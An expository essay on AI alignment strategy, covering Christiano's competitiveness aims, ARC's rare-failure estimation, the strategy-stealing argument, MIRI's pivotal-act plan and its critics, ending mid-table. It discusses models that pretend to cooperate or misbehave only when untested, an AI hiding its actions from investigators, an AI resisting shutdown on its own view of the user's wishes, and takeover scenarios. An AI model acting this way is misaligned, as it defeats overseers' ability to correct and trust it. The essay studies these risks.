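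Christiano thought simple mechanisms would be good enough for merging. Two equally powerful AIs could create a joint successor that gathers resources for both of them and later flips a coin to decide which of them controls everything. Wei Dai answered that this is fair only if both value resources in the same way. An AI that values every unit equally is indifferent between half of everything and an even chance of all of it, but an AI that values each extra unit less than the last would much rather have the half. Having promised to accept a coin flip would put the second AI at a disadvantage, and other AIs might exploit any such fixed rule.

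More generally, Christiano wanted to keep such problems separate from alignment. He called an AI "benign" if it is not actively optimising for something bad. A benign AI can still make mistakes or fail to protect its user from other AIs, just as a window is benign but won't keep out a message that drives you mad. This definition makes his technical goal clearer and easier to achieve. But an AI could meet that goal and still lose a contest with unaligned rivals, which was Wei Dai's worry. Christiano later addressed the general worry in an argument about whether aligned AIs can copy their rivals' strategies.

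Another commenter questioned whether unaligned AIs would be faster, because an AI that emerged from training might have goals as confused as those of humans and might also need a long time to work out what it wants. If so, the delay would not be unique to aligned AI.

### What alignment is worth if there are later hazards

Philosophical questions might also make alignment research less valuable, since humanity could survive dangerous AI and then be ruined by a later problem. Christiano argued that this effect is limited, using what he called a very crude model. In this model, P1 is the chance that the world coordinates well enough to avoid disaster before it develops AI that would be catastrophic if unaligned. P2 is the chance that it reaches that level of coordination before the next hazard after such AI, which might be a destructive technology or a philosophical problem.

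If there are no later hazards, solving alignment is worth 1 − P1, because it saves the world in every case where coordination comes too late for AI. A later hazard reduces this to P2 − P1, the probability that the world fails to coordinate in time for AI but succeeds in time for the next hazard. With P1 at 0.1 and P2 at 0.6, the value falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

Christiano argued that the value would fall by no more than half. This is equivalent to saying that if the world hasn't coordinated before dangerous AI arrives, it has at least a 50% chance of doing so before the next catastrophe (0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%, in the example). He added that he and Wei Dai both expected destructive technologies anyway, so philosophical problems would only bring the next deadline forward. If those problems lowered P2 from 0.6 to 0.5, the value would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

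Wei Dai thought 50% was really high. Christiano had argued elsewhere only that AI could help with coordination as much as it helps with destructive technology, and it isn't clear how 50% follows from that. If the chance is 20%, P2 is 0.28 and solving alignment is worth 0.18, a fifth of what it would be worth without later hazards.

Wei Dai also thought that the two kinds of hazard affect coordination differently. Most unaligned AIs would want to prevent the use of a destructive technology, since it could destroy them too. But they could gain from a philosophical problem that holds back only their aligned rivals, so they would have a reason not to coordinate at all. On this view, philosophical problems both bring the deadline forward and make agreement less likely at any given date.

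The 50% figure is an input to the model, so the model doesn't support it, but it does show how much depends on that figure. If the figure is low, aligning the first powerful AI mostly postpones the disaster, and work on coordination becomes more valuable by comparison. Christiano accepted that later hazards could make other kinds of work more valuable, but still thought alignment was probably the best use of his own time.

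### Kokotajlo's dilemma

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more technical problem in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. "Prosaic" alignment is Christiano's term for aligning AI built with roughly today's methods. Kokotajlo conjectured that the best AI will come from the best algorithms, trained on the best objectives in the best environments, and that an AI that lacks even one of these will be much less competitive. Suppose the best route to general intelligence is to train huge neural networks on a diverse collection of video games. Someone who wants a safe AI that wins honest debates in front of human judges has two options.

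Developers can train the AI to debate from the beginning, but it will then miss the training that makes its rivals intelligent, so it won't be competitive. Or they can train it on video games first and retrain it to debate afterwards. They would then be deliberately creating a capable system with its own goals, which are probably not the ones they want. The system might pretend to have the right goals during retraining. Kokotajlo had previously thought that safety schemes might produce such a system by accident, but he now thought a competitive scheme would have to produce one on purpose and then fix it.

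Christiano replied that he usually imagined developers training an agent alongside a question-answerer that knows everything the agent knows, with each step of training improving both. He agreed that adding the question-answerer afterwards would be a problem, because it would be less intelligent than the agent it was supposed to report on.

Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if its developers had simultaneously trained it to answer questions. Christiano thought it probably would if they did it carefully, and he split the issue into two questions. The first was whether a network could play StarCraft and answer questions about what it knows while being only slightly larger than one that just plays. He called the existence of such a network a key premise of his whole project and thought it reasonably likely, since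 the network would only have to report what it had already worked out. The second was whether training could find this network in only slightly more time, and he thought it probably could. Kokotajlo was pleased to have premises that people could test.

Another commenter suggested that language alone might contain enough structure to train a competitive AI, which could then help to build the next one. Kokotajlo accepted that his dilemma would not arise if learning to predict text could be relied on to produce systems without goals of their own, but he doubted that it could. He apparently added a later update to the thread, conceding that this had turned out to be roughly true and that he had been too sceptical, because language models trained only to predict text probably don't have goals or know their own situation.

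This concession covers only the first stage of training. Developers then train language models to succeed at tasks, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) Christiano writes that the resulting systems are not aligned with human intent. He warns that if developers penalise bad behaviour, the models may simply try harder to avoid the penalties. The retraining that Kokotajlo worried about has thus become normal practice, although the goals it has to correct seem to come from that later training, not from the text.

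### What the Alignment Research Center had achieved by 2026

By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). One of the problems ARC worked on early was how to get an AI to report what it knows, a general version of the StarCraft question. One researcher would propose a solution, and another would look for a case in which it failed. A solution that needed much more computing power than an unaligned AI counted as a failure.

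ARC later adopted a more concrete goal. According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC's researchers spent 2025 trying to understand a neural network's outputs better than they could by running it on random inputs. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, testers need about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If it misbehaves only on inputs that show it is not being tested, they may never see it.

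ARC's researchers therefore want to predict a network's behaviour from its internal workings. They conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that exploits the network's structure can estimate it at least as well for the same amount of computation. They call this the matching sampling principle. A researcher at ARC has described how the principle might eventually lead to an aligned AI. Developers would monitor training to detect each new piece of structure in the model, use that structure to improve their estimate of how likely the model is to fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

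Christiano still requires that making an AI safe not make it much less competitive. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it doesn't scale as well as training. The common alternative is to adjust details of training that don't affect competitiveness and hope that the model behaves well in new situations. ARC instead wants to train directly against bad behaviour in situations that nobody can reproduce in a laboratory, so that the method would work even if every competitive form of training produced models that only pretend to cooperate.

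The results so far are about much simpler problems. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, ARC's researchers found that methods using a network's internals could beat naive sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs, and then moved on to simpler networks with random weights. ARC also reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on a family of mathematical problems, estimating the expected values of random products. In 2026, it launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

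*ARC's research agenda*, a critique from 2026, counts one concrete result, an estimator for simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. This is a real test of the principle, but a random network hasn't learned anything, so the method has not yet been tested on the learned structure that makes an AI useful or dangerous. According to the critique, ARC also needs a way to detect structure during training, a way to handle the messy inputs an AI meets in the real world, and a mathematically precise measure of which outputs are bad.

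Christiano has a partial answer to the last of these. Developers could use the estimator to predict how likely an incident is to look horribly wrong if people investigate it. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even if nobody has defined "taking over". But this fails if the model can hide what it did from the investigators, and Christiano admits that the method is far from foolproof.

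He also says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. Explaining AlgZoo, its collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, would be a huge milestone. One of these networks has 432 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the largest AI models have trillions. One commenter claimed to have explained that network exactly, using a private tool, but ARC had not confirmed it. ARC has a small staff for such an ambitious project. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts the work at the equivalent of one to ten full-time people. By 2026, ARC had produced neither a method for aligning a leading AI system nor a proof that none exists.

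Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026 and now describes its work as a backup plan. He puts the chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20% to 30%. By this he means that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. The riskier of its two main bets is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. If this bet fails, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months. Overall, he estimates that ARC's work might, for example, reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

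He has also become less confident that coordination could make up for the lack of a recipe. He expects even a very good effort to delay AI would gain months or years, not decades. He thinks a four-year delay to uncontrollable AI is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of severe risk.

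## The strategy-stealing argument: what equal ability would secure

If Christiano's programme succeeded, people could build an aligned AI as capable as any unaligned one. But somebody might still build an unaligned AI, by mistake or on purpose, and it might gain power in ways that people could not or would not match. So it isn't obvious that equal ability would be enough.

In his 2019 post *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups with 1% each. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people together should keep 99%.

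The argument works only if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain similar influence. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. He adds that the influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

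### Taylor's theorem

The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share. Shares are never negative and add up to one, and they may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' actions swaps their shares, so that nobody starts in a better position. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together.

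Taylor proved that a coalition with at least k/(k+1) of the players, for a whole number k, can expect at least k/(k+1) of the shares, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The coalition must know the other side's strategy, though not its actual moves. It splits into k groups, each the same size as the other side, and any players left over can do what they like. Each group picks its actions independently, with the same probabilities as the other side. By symmetry, each group expects the same share as the other side, so the other side can expect at most 1/(k+1). If the coalition has 99 of 100 players, k is 99 and the other side can expect at most 1%.

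Smaller majorities get a weaker guarantee. Three players out of five have k = 1, so they can count on only half of the shares, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that nobody can improve on this bound. In one example, five players start with a dollar each and choose red or blue. Those who chose the more popular colour each pay a dollar, and the others divide the money. Two allies choose different colours. The other three do best by splitting two and one, which leaves each group with $2.50 in total.

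A coalition with fewer than half the players has no useful guarantee. Taylor constructed a game in which the players who choose the most popular option divide everything. A majority can secretly pick an option at random, and everyone else has to guess it. With 100 players and a million options, the players outside the majority can expect less than a millionth of the total. The argument therefore helps people only if they start with most of the resources. One reader of Christiano's post wondered how people would get that share, since unaligned systems would probably end up with the majority if developers deployed AI without knowing how to align it. A 99-to-1 start makes more sense if alignment is mostly solved but somebody still builds an unaligned AI.

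The name comes from an older argument about two-player games. Suppose a game is symmetric and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a guaranteed winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that same strategy. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The first player in this argument doesn't need to watch the opponent and copy their moves. Christiano likewise imagines an aligned AI finding its strategy by the same means as an unaligned one, so it need not always be one move behind.

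Taylor's theorem requires the majority to know its rivals' strategy, and she was unsure how to apply it outside a game. The best way to gain resources depends on where an actor is and what it already has, so copying a rival's strategy means working out how the rival turns its circumstances into a plan. Christiano admits he has no clean argument for his assumption. He finds it plausible because most ways of gaining influence involve gathering resources, and an aligned AI can do that just as an unaligned one would, but for a different owner.

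### Differences in growth

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be unable to align capable AI. If every smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building a smart AI would be a good strategy for someone who wants paperclips and a bad one for everybody else. He sees a weaker version of this problem in human institutions, which may be easier to build around short-term metrics than around what people care about.

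Aligned AI can be less capable than its rivals in some domains, but it needs to match them in whatever makes resources grow, such as research, investment and manufacturing, because a disadvantage there compounds. An aligned AI that writes worse novels may lose the market for novels, but its share of everything else does not keep shrinking as a result.

Suppose the unaligned side starts with 1% and grows 10 percentage points a year faster, continuously compounded. The two sides are equal when e^(0.1*t*) = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / 0.1, or about 46 years. With a 100-point difference, it takes about 4.6 years. A better start doesn't help much. If people started with 99.9%, the two sides would still be equal in 69 years with a 10-point difference.

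A ten-point difference is huge in today's economy but might be small in one that doubles every year. A useful measure is therefore how much the aligned side's resources will have grown by the time the unaligned side catches up, if the aligned side again starts with a 99-to-1 advantage.

| Growth rate of the unaligned side | Growth of the aligned side before the two are level |
|---|---|
| 10% higher than the aligned side's | about 90 billion billion times |
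| Twice the aligned side's | 99 times |
| Ten times the aligned side's | 1.7 times |

If the unaligned side grew 10% faster, both sides would almost certainly run out of room to grow on Earth long before it caught up. If it grew ten times as fast, it would catch up before the aligned side had doubled. This supports Christiano's earlier view that society can tolerate a 10% gap but probably not a tenfold one.

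The calculation assumes that the majority does nothing while its share of resources shrinks. Christiano points out that a large coalition doesn't have to copy a minority's strategies, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. With a 10-point difference, the unaligned side takes about 24 years to reach a tenth of all resources and another 22 to reach half, so people would have time to notice and respond. With a 100-point difference, they would have a little over two years between a tenth and half.

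### Wants that get in the way

Equal ability does not guarantee equal influence if people want things that an unaligned AI doesn't. People care about the present as well as the distant future. If an AI with 1% of resources spends all of them on long-run influence and people spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage and suggests the majority might win some of it back by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value if people would, on reflection, have wanted to save more.

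Whether the loss happens only once also depends on how people save. If they set aside a tenth of their resources and let it grow untouched, that tenth can grow as fast as the AI's resources. But if they consume nine tenths of their returns every year, their resources grow at a tenth of the AI's rate, which is the worst case in the table.

People also have scruples about how they gain resources. Christiano thinks that if these scruples are strong, the strategy-stealing assumption probably fails unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. Matching the AI's abilities doesn't remove this handicap, but a lead in some productive field could make up for it.

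Unaligned AIs may also find it easier to cooperate, because their goals may be easier to write down. Several of them could agree on an explicit compromise and act as an efficient coalition, while people argue over how to run a joint venture. The 99 groups would then be less effective than the AI even if each of their systems was just as capable. Christiano suggests that people could divide a coalition's proceeds fairly, let members vote to overrule certain uses of them, or hold lotteries that concentrate influence in fewer hands. He thinks these arrangements are good enough that coordination won't be a big problem, though they work best among people who trust each other. The ability that matters here is making and keeping agreements, and aligned AI could help with that even if it were worse than its rivals at much else.

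### Threats and manipulation

In Taylor's game the total is fixed, so nobody can gain by threatening to destroy it. In the real world, an unaligned minority with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. Those who hold the other 99% can't copy this threat if they care about the world. Christiano had no strong view about how serious this is, but he could imagine it being a big deal.

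Wei Dai later built a small game that shows how a threat can work between equals. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. A values a victory by B at 2, while B values a victory by A at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

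B would press the button, because pressing is worth 1.8 to B (0.6 × 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. A can work this out in advance. For A, pressing first is worth 1.8, passing is worth 1.2 (0.6 × 2), and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders and nobody presses the button. The players have the same options and the same odds, but B gets everything because A would rather lose than risk ruin.

People are also physically fragile. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano notes that machines have weaknesses too, since they rely on complex infrastructure. He worries less about reckless agents destroying the world by accident, because he thinks extinction is much easier to cause deliberately.

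People need strong defences against threats of this sort in a few domains, such as biology and computer security, and they need to be able to find hidden AI projects. Parity may not be enough in those domains if attacking is easier than defending. One commenter thought that with current technology a group controlling 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory, because it could strike before anyone knew it existed. The commenter gave no calculation, but if the claim is even roughly true, a 99% share of resources gives people very little protection.

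Manipulation creates a similar weak point, since a rival can redirect an aligned AI by changing what its user wants. Here too, matching the rival's ability to persuade would not restore the symmetry, because an AI with a fixed goal has no human user to persuade. Christiano thinks people could protect themselves by talking to others only in extremely controlled environments, but that they might be unwilling to do so. Aligned AI that is very good at detecting manipulation could make such precautions less necessary.

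A simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, might also win converts more easily than a subtle one, and people with subtler values could not copy its methods. Christiano thinks this matters more than the risk of a rival manipulating an AI's user, because it could happen before powerful AI exists. He worries much less about the ordinary change in values between generations, although he calls it the most important historical failure of strategy-stealing. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to make later generations share them. Christiano is inclined to accept this kind of change, since it produced his own values.

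He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on, and that researchers can study the exceptions afterwards. Several readers thought his list of exceptions showed that the assumption was mostly false. Among the exceptions, rough parity is enough in the domains that drive growth, but defence against attack and manipulation may require an aligned AI to be better than its rivals.

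### An AI that defers to its user

Wei Dai also doubted that the kind of AI Christiano wanted to build could use an unaligned AI's strategies at all. Christiano's AI was supposed to serve its user's short-term preferences, including the user's wish to stay in control. An unaligned AI would plan directly for its long-term goal, and its plan might depend on a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes many years to develop. If the user didn't realise these were valuable, an AI that waited for instructions would not pursue them.

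Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like wanting the AI to acquire flexible influence and leave the user in control of it than wanting to start a car company. The user doesn't need to know which resources will be useful. If the AI knows that other agents are gathering more useful resources than it is, the user would want it to gather those resources too.

Wei Dai answered with an example from chess, in which a person playing a superhuman program may know that the program is getting better positions but be unable to respond except by handing every decision to another program that simply tries to win. He suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two ways. In arguments about safety, the phrase seemed to mean narrow requests that a user could understand and check, but in arguments about competitiveness it seemed to mean a broad instruction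 to gain influence by whatever means the AI thought best.

Christiano said the narrow versions were steps in training, and that the AI people finally used would be more capable. He also said he meant the preferences a user would have on reflection, not whatever the user happened to say. This answers the objection about competitiveness, because the AI can act on knowledge that its user lacks. But it makes safety depend on the AI's judgement of what the user would want. Wei Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist being switched off by its user if it believed the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano allowed that developers might want to make the AI accept correction even against the user's considered preferences. This would be safer, but the AI would again have to wait for people who understand less than it does.

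### Can goodness compete?

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith argued that good values might be a handicap even if aligning AI required no trade-offs. He set aside the concern that human workers will eventually be less efficient than machines, because AIs could do the work in service of human values. He worried instead that some values are better suited to winning.

Carlsmith distinguishes this from competition that leaves everyone worse off. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so both have a reason to agree to limits. A paperclip maximiser might agree not to waste resources in a race to colonise space, because it wants to turn those resources into paperclips. But an agent with what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible, would have no reason to agree. It might burn a whole galaxy to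 reach the next one 1% faster, which no agent with a use for the galaxy would do.

Wei Dai's toy model of a race into space can illustrate the handicap. Two players each own half of a galaxy. Each can burn any part of its half to compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to how much each burned. If both value whatever they have left at the end, each burns half of its resources and they split the second galaxy evenly. Both would gain by agreeing to burn less. If one player is a locust that burns everything, the other does best by burning about 41% of its own resources, and it gets only 29% of the second galaxy. Although the players have equal resources and ability, the locust wins the larger share only because it doesn't care how much it burns.

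This result depends on the assumption that burning more resources always wins more. Another participant in the discussion thought that a very small fraction of a galaxy's resources could send probes at close to the maximum possible speed, in which case burning the rest would gain almost nothing. Wei Dai replied that a player could use the extra resources to send more ships, but the discussion did not settle the matter.

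A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, in which case locusts could not take what others had already settled. On that view, ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter thought two other dangers might be just as serious. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached and that someone with few resources might be able to trigger. The other is a race to launch probes, which would favour people who don't stop to reflect.

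Carlsmith conceded to a questioner that it was slightly unfair to choose, from all possible values, the ones that would do best against good values. Real competitors might have scruples or weaknesses of their own. Another questioner suggested that competition often rewards goodness, since companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve those who can pay, who may not have good values. He also thought that a world of locusts might not be worthless, because locusts would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and fight each other, and consciousness might come with intelligence.

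He still thinks the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal, at least against locust-like values. He considers measures such as banning the creation of agents with those values and limiting space colonisation, reproduction, technology and military power. These measures frighten him because they could lead to tyranny or stagnation. One questioner proposed allowing all values except locust-like ones. This would need far less control than limiting competition in general, but somebody would still have to detect violations and be strong enough to stop them.

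## MIRI's plan for one decisive task

An aligned AI does not have to keep up with unaligned rivals for decades if somebody can use it early to stop people from building unaligned ones. MIRI's 2017 strategy rested on this idea. A careful project would build the least capable AI that could stabilise the situation, use it for one task, and leave the harder questions until afterwards.

### Working backwards from a good future

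MIRI (2017) worked backward from the outcome it wanted. People eventually have to work out what kind of future is best, and they will probably make catastrophic mistakes if they hurry. They therefore need a long stable period, which can't begin while somebody might soon destroy the world with a badly made AGI. MIRI called this time of danger the acute risk period. It expected that ending it would take new technology, and that the quickest way to get that technology was to have an AGI carry out a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks.

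The AGI would have to be aligned, but it would need only the abilities required for those tasks. To build it, a project would need a technological lead and a detailed understanding of how its own system solved problems. That would be possible only if leading researchers had chosen to pursue a kind of AGI that people can understand.

MIRI considered this the most plausible way for things to go well, but was not predicting that they would. It did not plan to build the AGI itself. Its research was about the last link, the choice of an understandable design. The project that built the AGI would need tight security, secrecy about its research, trustworthy leaders and a heavy commitment to alignment, and MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

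Someone in the discussion under Taylor's post, probably Soares, had described much the same strategy. He wanted to build the minimum AI system that could stabilise the situation, use it to gain a great deal of time, and then work out what to do with the future. He pleaded with developers not to use their first superhuman AI for "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. Wei Dai had thought MIRI was too optimistic about solving philosophical problems, but said he might disagree much less if the plan was to gain enough time to solve them without rushing.

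Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that developers of a "minimal aligned AGI" should keep its abilities to the bare minimum and over-engineer it for safety. Some readers had taken the term to mean an AGI with minimal alignment.

### Which acts would be enough

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use it for events that secure a good outcome for humanity or make one much more likely. The definition is deliberately strict because people who would rather work on an easier problem can nearly always argue that it is somehow relevant to AI risk.

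Yudkowsky's metaphor is a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, some red (good) and some black (catastrophic). Dealing the cards 1% more slowly changes very little. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, whereas raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. Curing cancer isn't pivotal, because researchers would go on dealing from the same deck.

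In one of Arbital's examples, an AI builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them on computers at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they live through about 27 years in a day. This wouldn't save the world by itself, because the researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but it would remove the time pressure. The wiki entry *Pivotal act* takes a blunter example from a discussion between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo: building self-replicating microscopic machines and using them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI.

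The definition does not require one company to act alone or to use force. Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

### What the AI can lack

An AI that could do either of these things would be superhuman at some kinds of engineering. It would also have to understand its instructions and plan well enough to finish the job. But it could be useless at investing, politics or running a company, and it would not need to win any customers. It might even lack whole faculties. One proposal is a "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands the material world very well but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail.

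Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes the general type, an AI that carries out a series of human orders, each of limited scope. The alternative is a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. Yudkowsky thought that aiming for a task AI instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Part of the improvement comes from giving the AI a goal it can finish. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of an enchanted broomstick that has to fill a cauldron. If the broomstick maximizes the probability of success, it can always do a little more, by adding another bucket, then posting a guard, then removing anyone who might tip the cauldron over. If it only needs a 95% chance of success, it gains nothing from extra effort after reaching that level. But every process inside the AI has to be limited in this way, because one that maximizes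 memory efficiency could keep expanding after the cauldron is full.

A task AI can also ask people questions before and during its work, and its designers don't have to describe everything people value. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients is hard, but probably easier than giving it a complete account of right and wrong. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AI that can paint all cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars.

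The choice of task also affects safety. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, held that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for stopping later AGIs from destroying the world six months afterwards. He judged a plan's danger by the thinking it requires of the AI, not by how risky its physical actions look. A plan that involves alarming machinery could therefore be safer than one that requires the AI to persuade a parliament.

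It is much less clear that anyone can build an AI with such an uneven set of abilities. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that an AGI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and thinking about planes, so designers can't make one strong and the other weak. If superhuman engineering comes from general intelligence, the AI may be good at deception and hacking too. The plan doesn't need those abilities, but if designers can't leave them out, they lose much of the safety that the limits were supposed to provide.

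Another researcher doubted that a limited task is easier to specify than what people want. The researcher argued that what an agent wants is a natural concept that may have a short mathematical description, whereas an order to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects is complicated because "undesirable side effects" covers so much. Yudkowsky replied that developers would have to discover what people want in situations far beyond anything they could test at safe levels of intelligence, which he thought was much harder than making an AI accept correction. A colleague at MIRI added that, whichever problem is harder in principle, only the limited task looked feasible within a year or two of the first AGI.

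### The cost of asking people

Christiano objected in the comments on *Task-directed AGI* that an AI that waits for orders would be "obviously operating at an incredible disadvantage". People would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. They would need advice from AIs, which would in turn need human decisions. If every decision requires ten others, and each of those requires ten more, after three rounds people have 1,111 decisions to make instead of one.

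Christiano preferred an AI that predicts what instruction a person would give and consults the person only occasionally. Yudkowsky worried that such an AI would search for a plan that people would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. Christiano thought prediction errors would usually cause more ordinary failures than this, because an AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that people won't knowingly give an order that would kill them. They did not resolve the disagreement.

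The disadvantage is much less serious for an AI with one job. If the job involves a thousand decisions that each take a person a day to check, fifty people can check them all in twenty working days. An AI competing in the wider economy would need such supervision for as long as the competition lasted. Christiano's objection is therefore a good reason not to expect task AIs to match their rivals generally, but MIRI's plan doesn't require them to do so.

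### Why the plan still needs a lead

In Kokotajlo's terms, the date is crucial to the plan, while cost hardly matters and performance matters only for the chosen task. The project's lead has to cover the extra time it spends on safety and the time needed to carry out the act. A project with a twelve-month lead could spend eight months on safety and three on the act. That schedule would fail with a six-month lead if the rival's AI were dangerous as soon as it worked, however good the project's own AI was at its task.

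MIRI also expected that aligning most kinds of AGI after it was built would delay developers by several years. Few leads would be that long, so the project would have to start from a suitable design. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff had recently concluded that AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had thought, which left less time to find such a design. A lead is also easy to lose, because even if nobody steals the project's secrets, a researcher can resign and take what they have learned to a competitor.

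Unlike Christiano's programme, MIRI's plan needs only one safe design, but its developers must finish first and have an act ready that makes whatever later developers build irrelevant.

### Whether a safe AI could be strong enough

By 2022, Yudkowsky thought that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop other people from building a dangerous one. In *AGI Ruin*, he argued that no such "pivotal weak act" exists. He wrote that nobody had named one, and that if an act required no superhuman ability, people could do it now. The AI would therefore have to be powerful, and he believed that nobody knew how to align a powerful AI.

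Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that performed a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This is a very low standard for a "safe" AI, and he thought the field was not on course to meet it.

The weak step in the argument is concluding that a task requires a dangerous AI because people can't do it now. Some projects are beyond people only because they would take too long. Suppose a technology requires 10,000 person-years of competent research. A thousand researchers would need ten years, but 100,000 copies of an AI that works no faster or better than a person would need about five weeks, if they can divide up the work. None of the copies has to be superhuman at anything. The example shows that Yudkowsky's dilemma leaves out an important possibility, but it doesn't refute him, because some parts of the work have to happen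 in sequence and 100,000 AIs acting together might be dangerous even if each is harmless alone.

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which summarizes an exchange that began in late 2022, gives Soares's answer to this. He thought there were deep reasons why training an AI to do research that makes a real difference would itself be dangerous. If he is right, the copies are unsafe before they start work. If an AI can do useful research without acquiring dangerous goals, there may be a level of ability that is both strong enough and safe enough. Nobody has thought of a weak pivotal act, but that doesn't settle the question, especially since the best candidate might be ordinary research done very quickly.

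### Many AIs and no decisive act

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano rejected the search for a single decisive act. He thought aligned AIs could reduce the danger by doing many ordinary things, none of which had to be pivotal by itself, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly enough to change policy, and taking up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow. He also pointed out that a company powerful enough to impose a limited policy on the world, such as restrictions on computers, could impose almost anything, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

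A commenter on *pivotal acts means something specific* made the related complaint that the concept encourages people to look for heroic actions, which is mostly not how anyone makes a complex system safer. The commenter also objected that it makes a sharp distinction where the differences are gradual.

An obvious objection to small improvements is that they leave people facing the same risk again and again. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year, the chance of at least one in twenty years is about 88%. If ordinary safety work halves the yearly risk only once, the total is still about 64%. But if it halves the risk again every year, the total never exceeds about 19%, even though no single year's work is decisive. Christiano's alternative therefore depends on whether defences keep improving faster than the danger grows. Yudkowsky expected the danger to grow very fast once several groups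 had AGI, which would leave little time for gradual improvement.

Christiano's alternative also requires more of aligned AI. To take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would use, aligned AI has to be nearly as good at exploiting them. It also has to be widespread, because an AI in one laboratory can't defend the world's computers or staff the world's research institutes. Giving up the decisive act therefore brings back much of the need for competitiveness that MIRI's plan was designed to avoid.

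### How rivals would react

In 2022, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued that merely intending to perform a pivotal act could do harm. He thought a company planning to shut down everyone else's AI projects would frighten its rivals into racing. Its employees might stop trusting each other, since any of them could turn against the plan. If the company obtained a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before its competitors could defend themselves.

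His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argued that the company would have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive might well wonder whether one of them would leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company for the greater good. Critch was glad that no successful AI laboratory was planning such an act, at least not by itself. He still thought the world might need a pivotal outcome, but wanted it to come from a process involving many institutions.

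An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Claim*, models the effect on rivals as a game between two equally capable developers. Whoever builds the first friendly AI immediately controls all other AI development, but racing may cause a catastrophe. Both developers value a catastrophe at −1 and the status quo at 0. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 30% whether one or both race, and each is equally likely to win if both do. A developer values its own victory at 1 and its rival's at −0.5. The table gives its expected payoffs.

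| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −0.65 |
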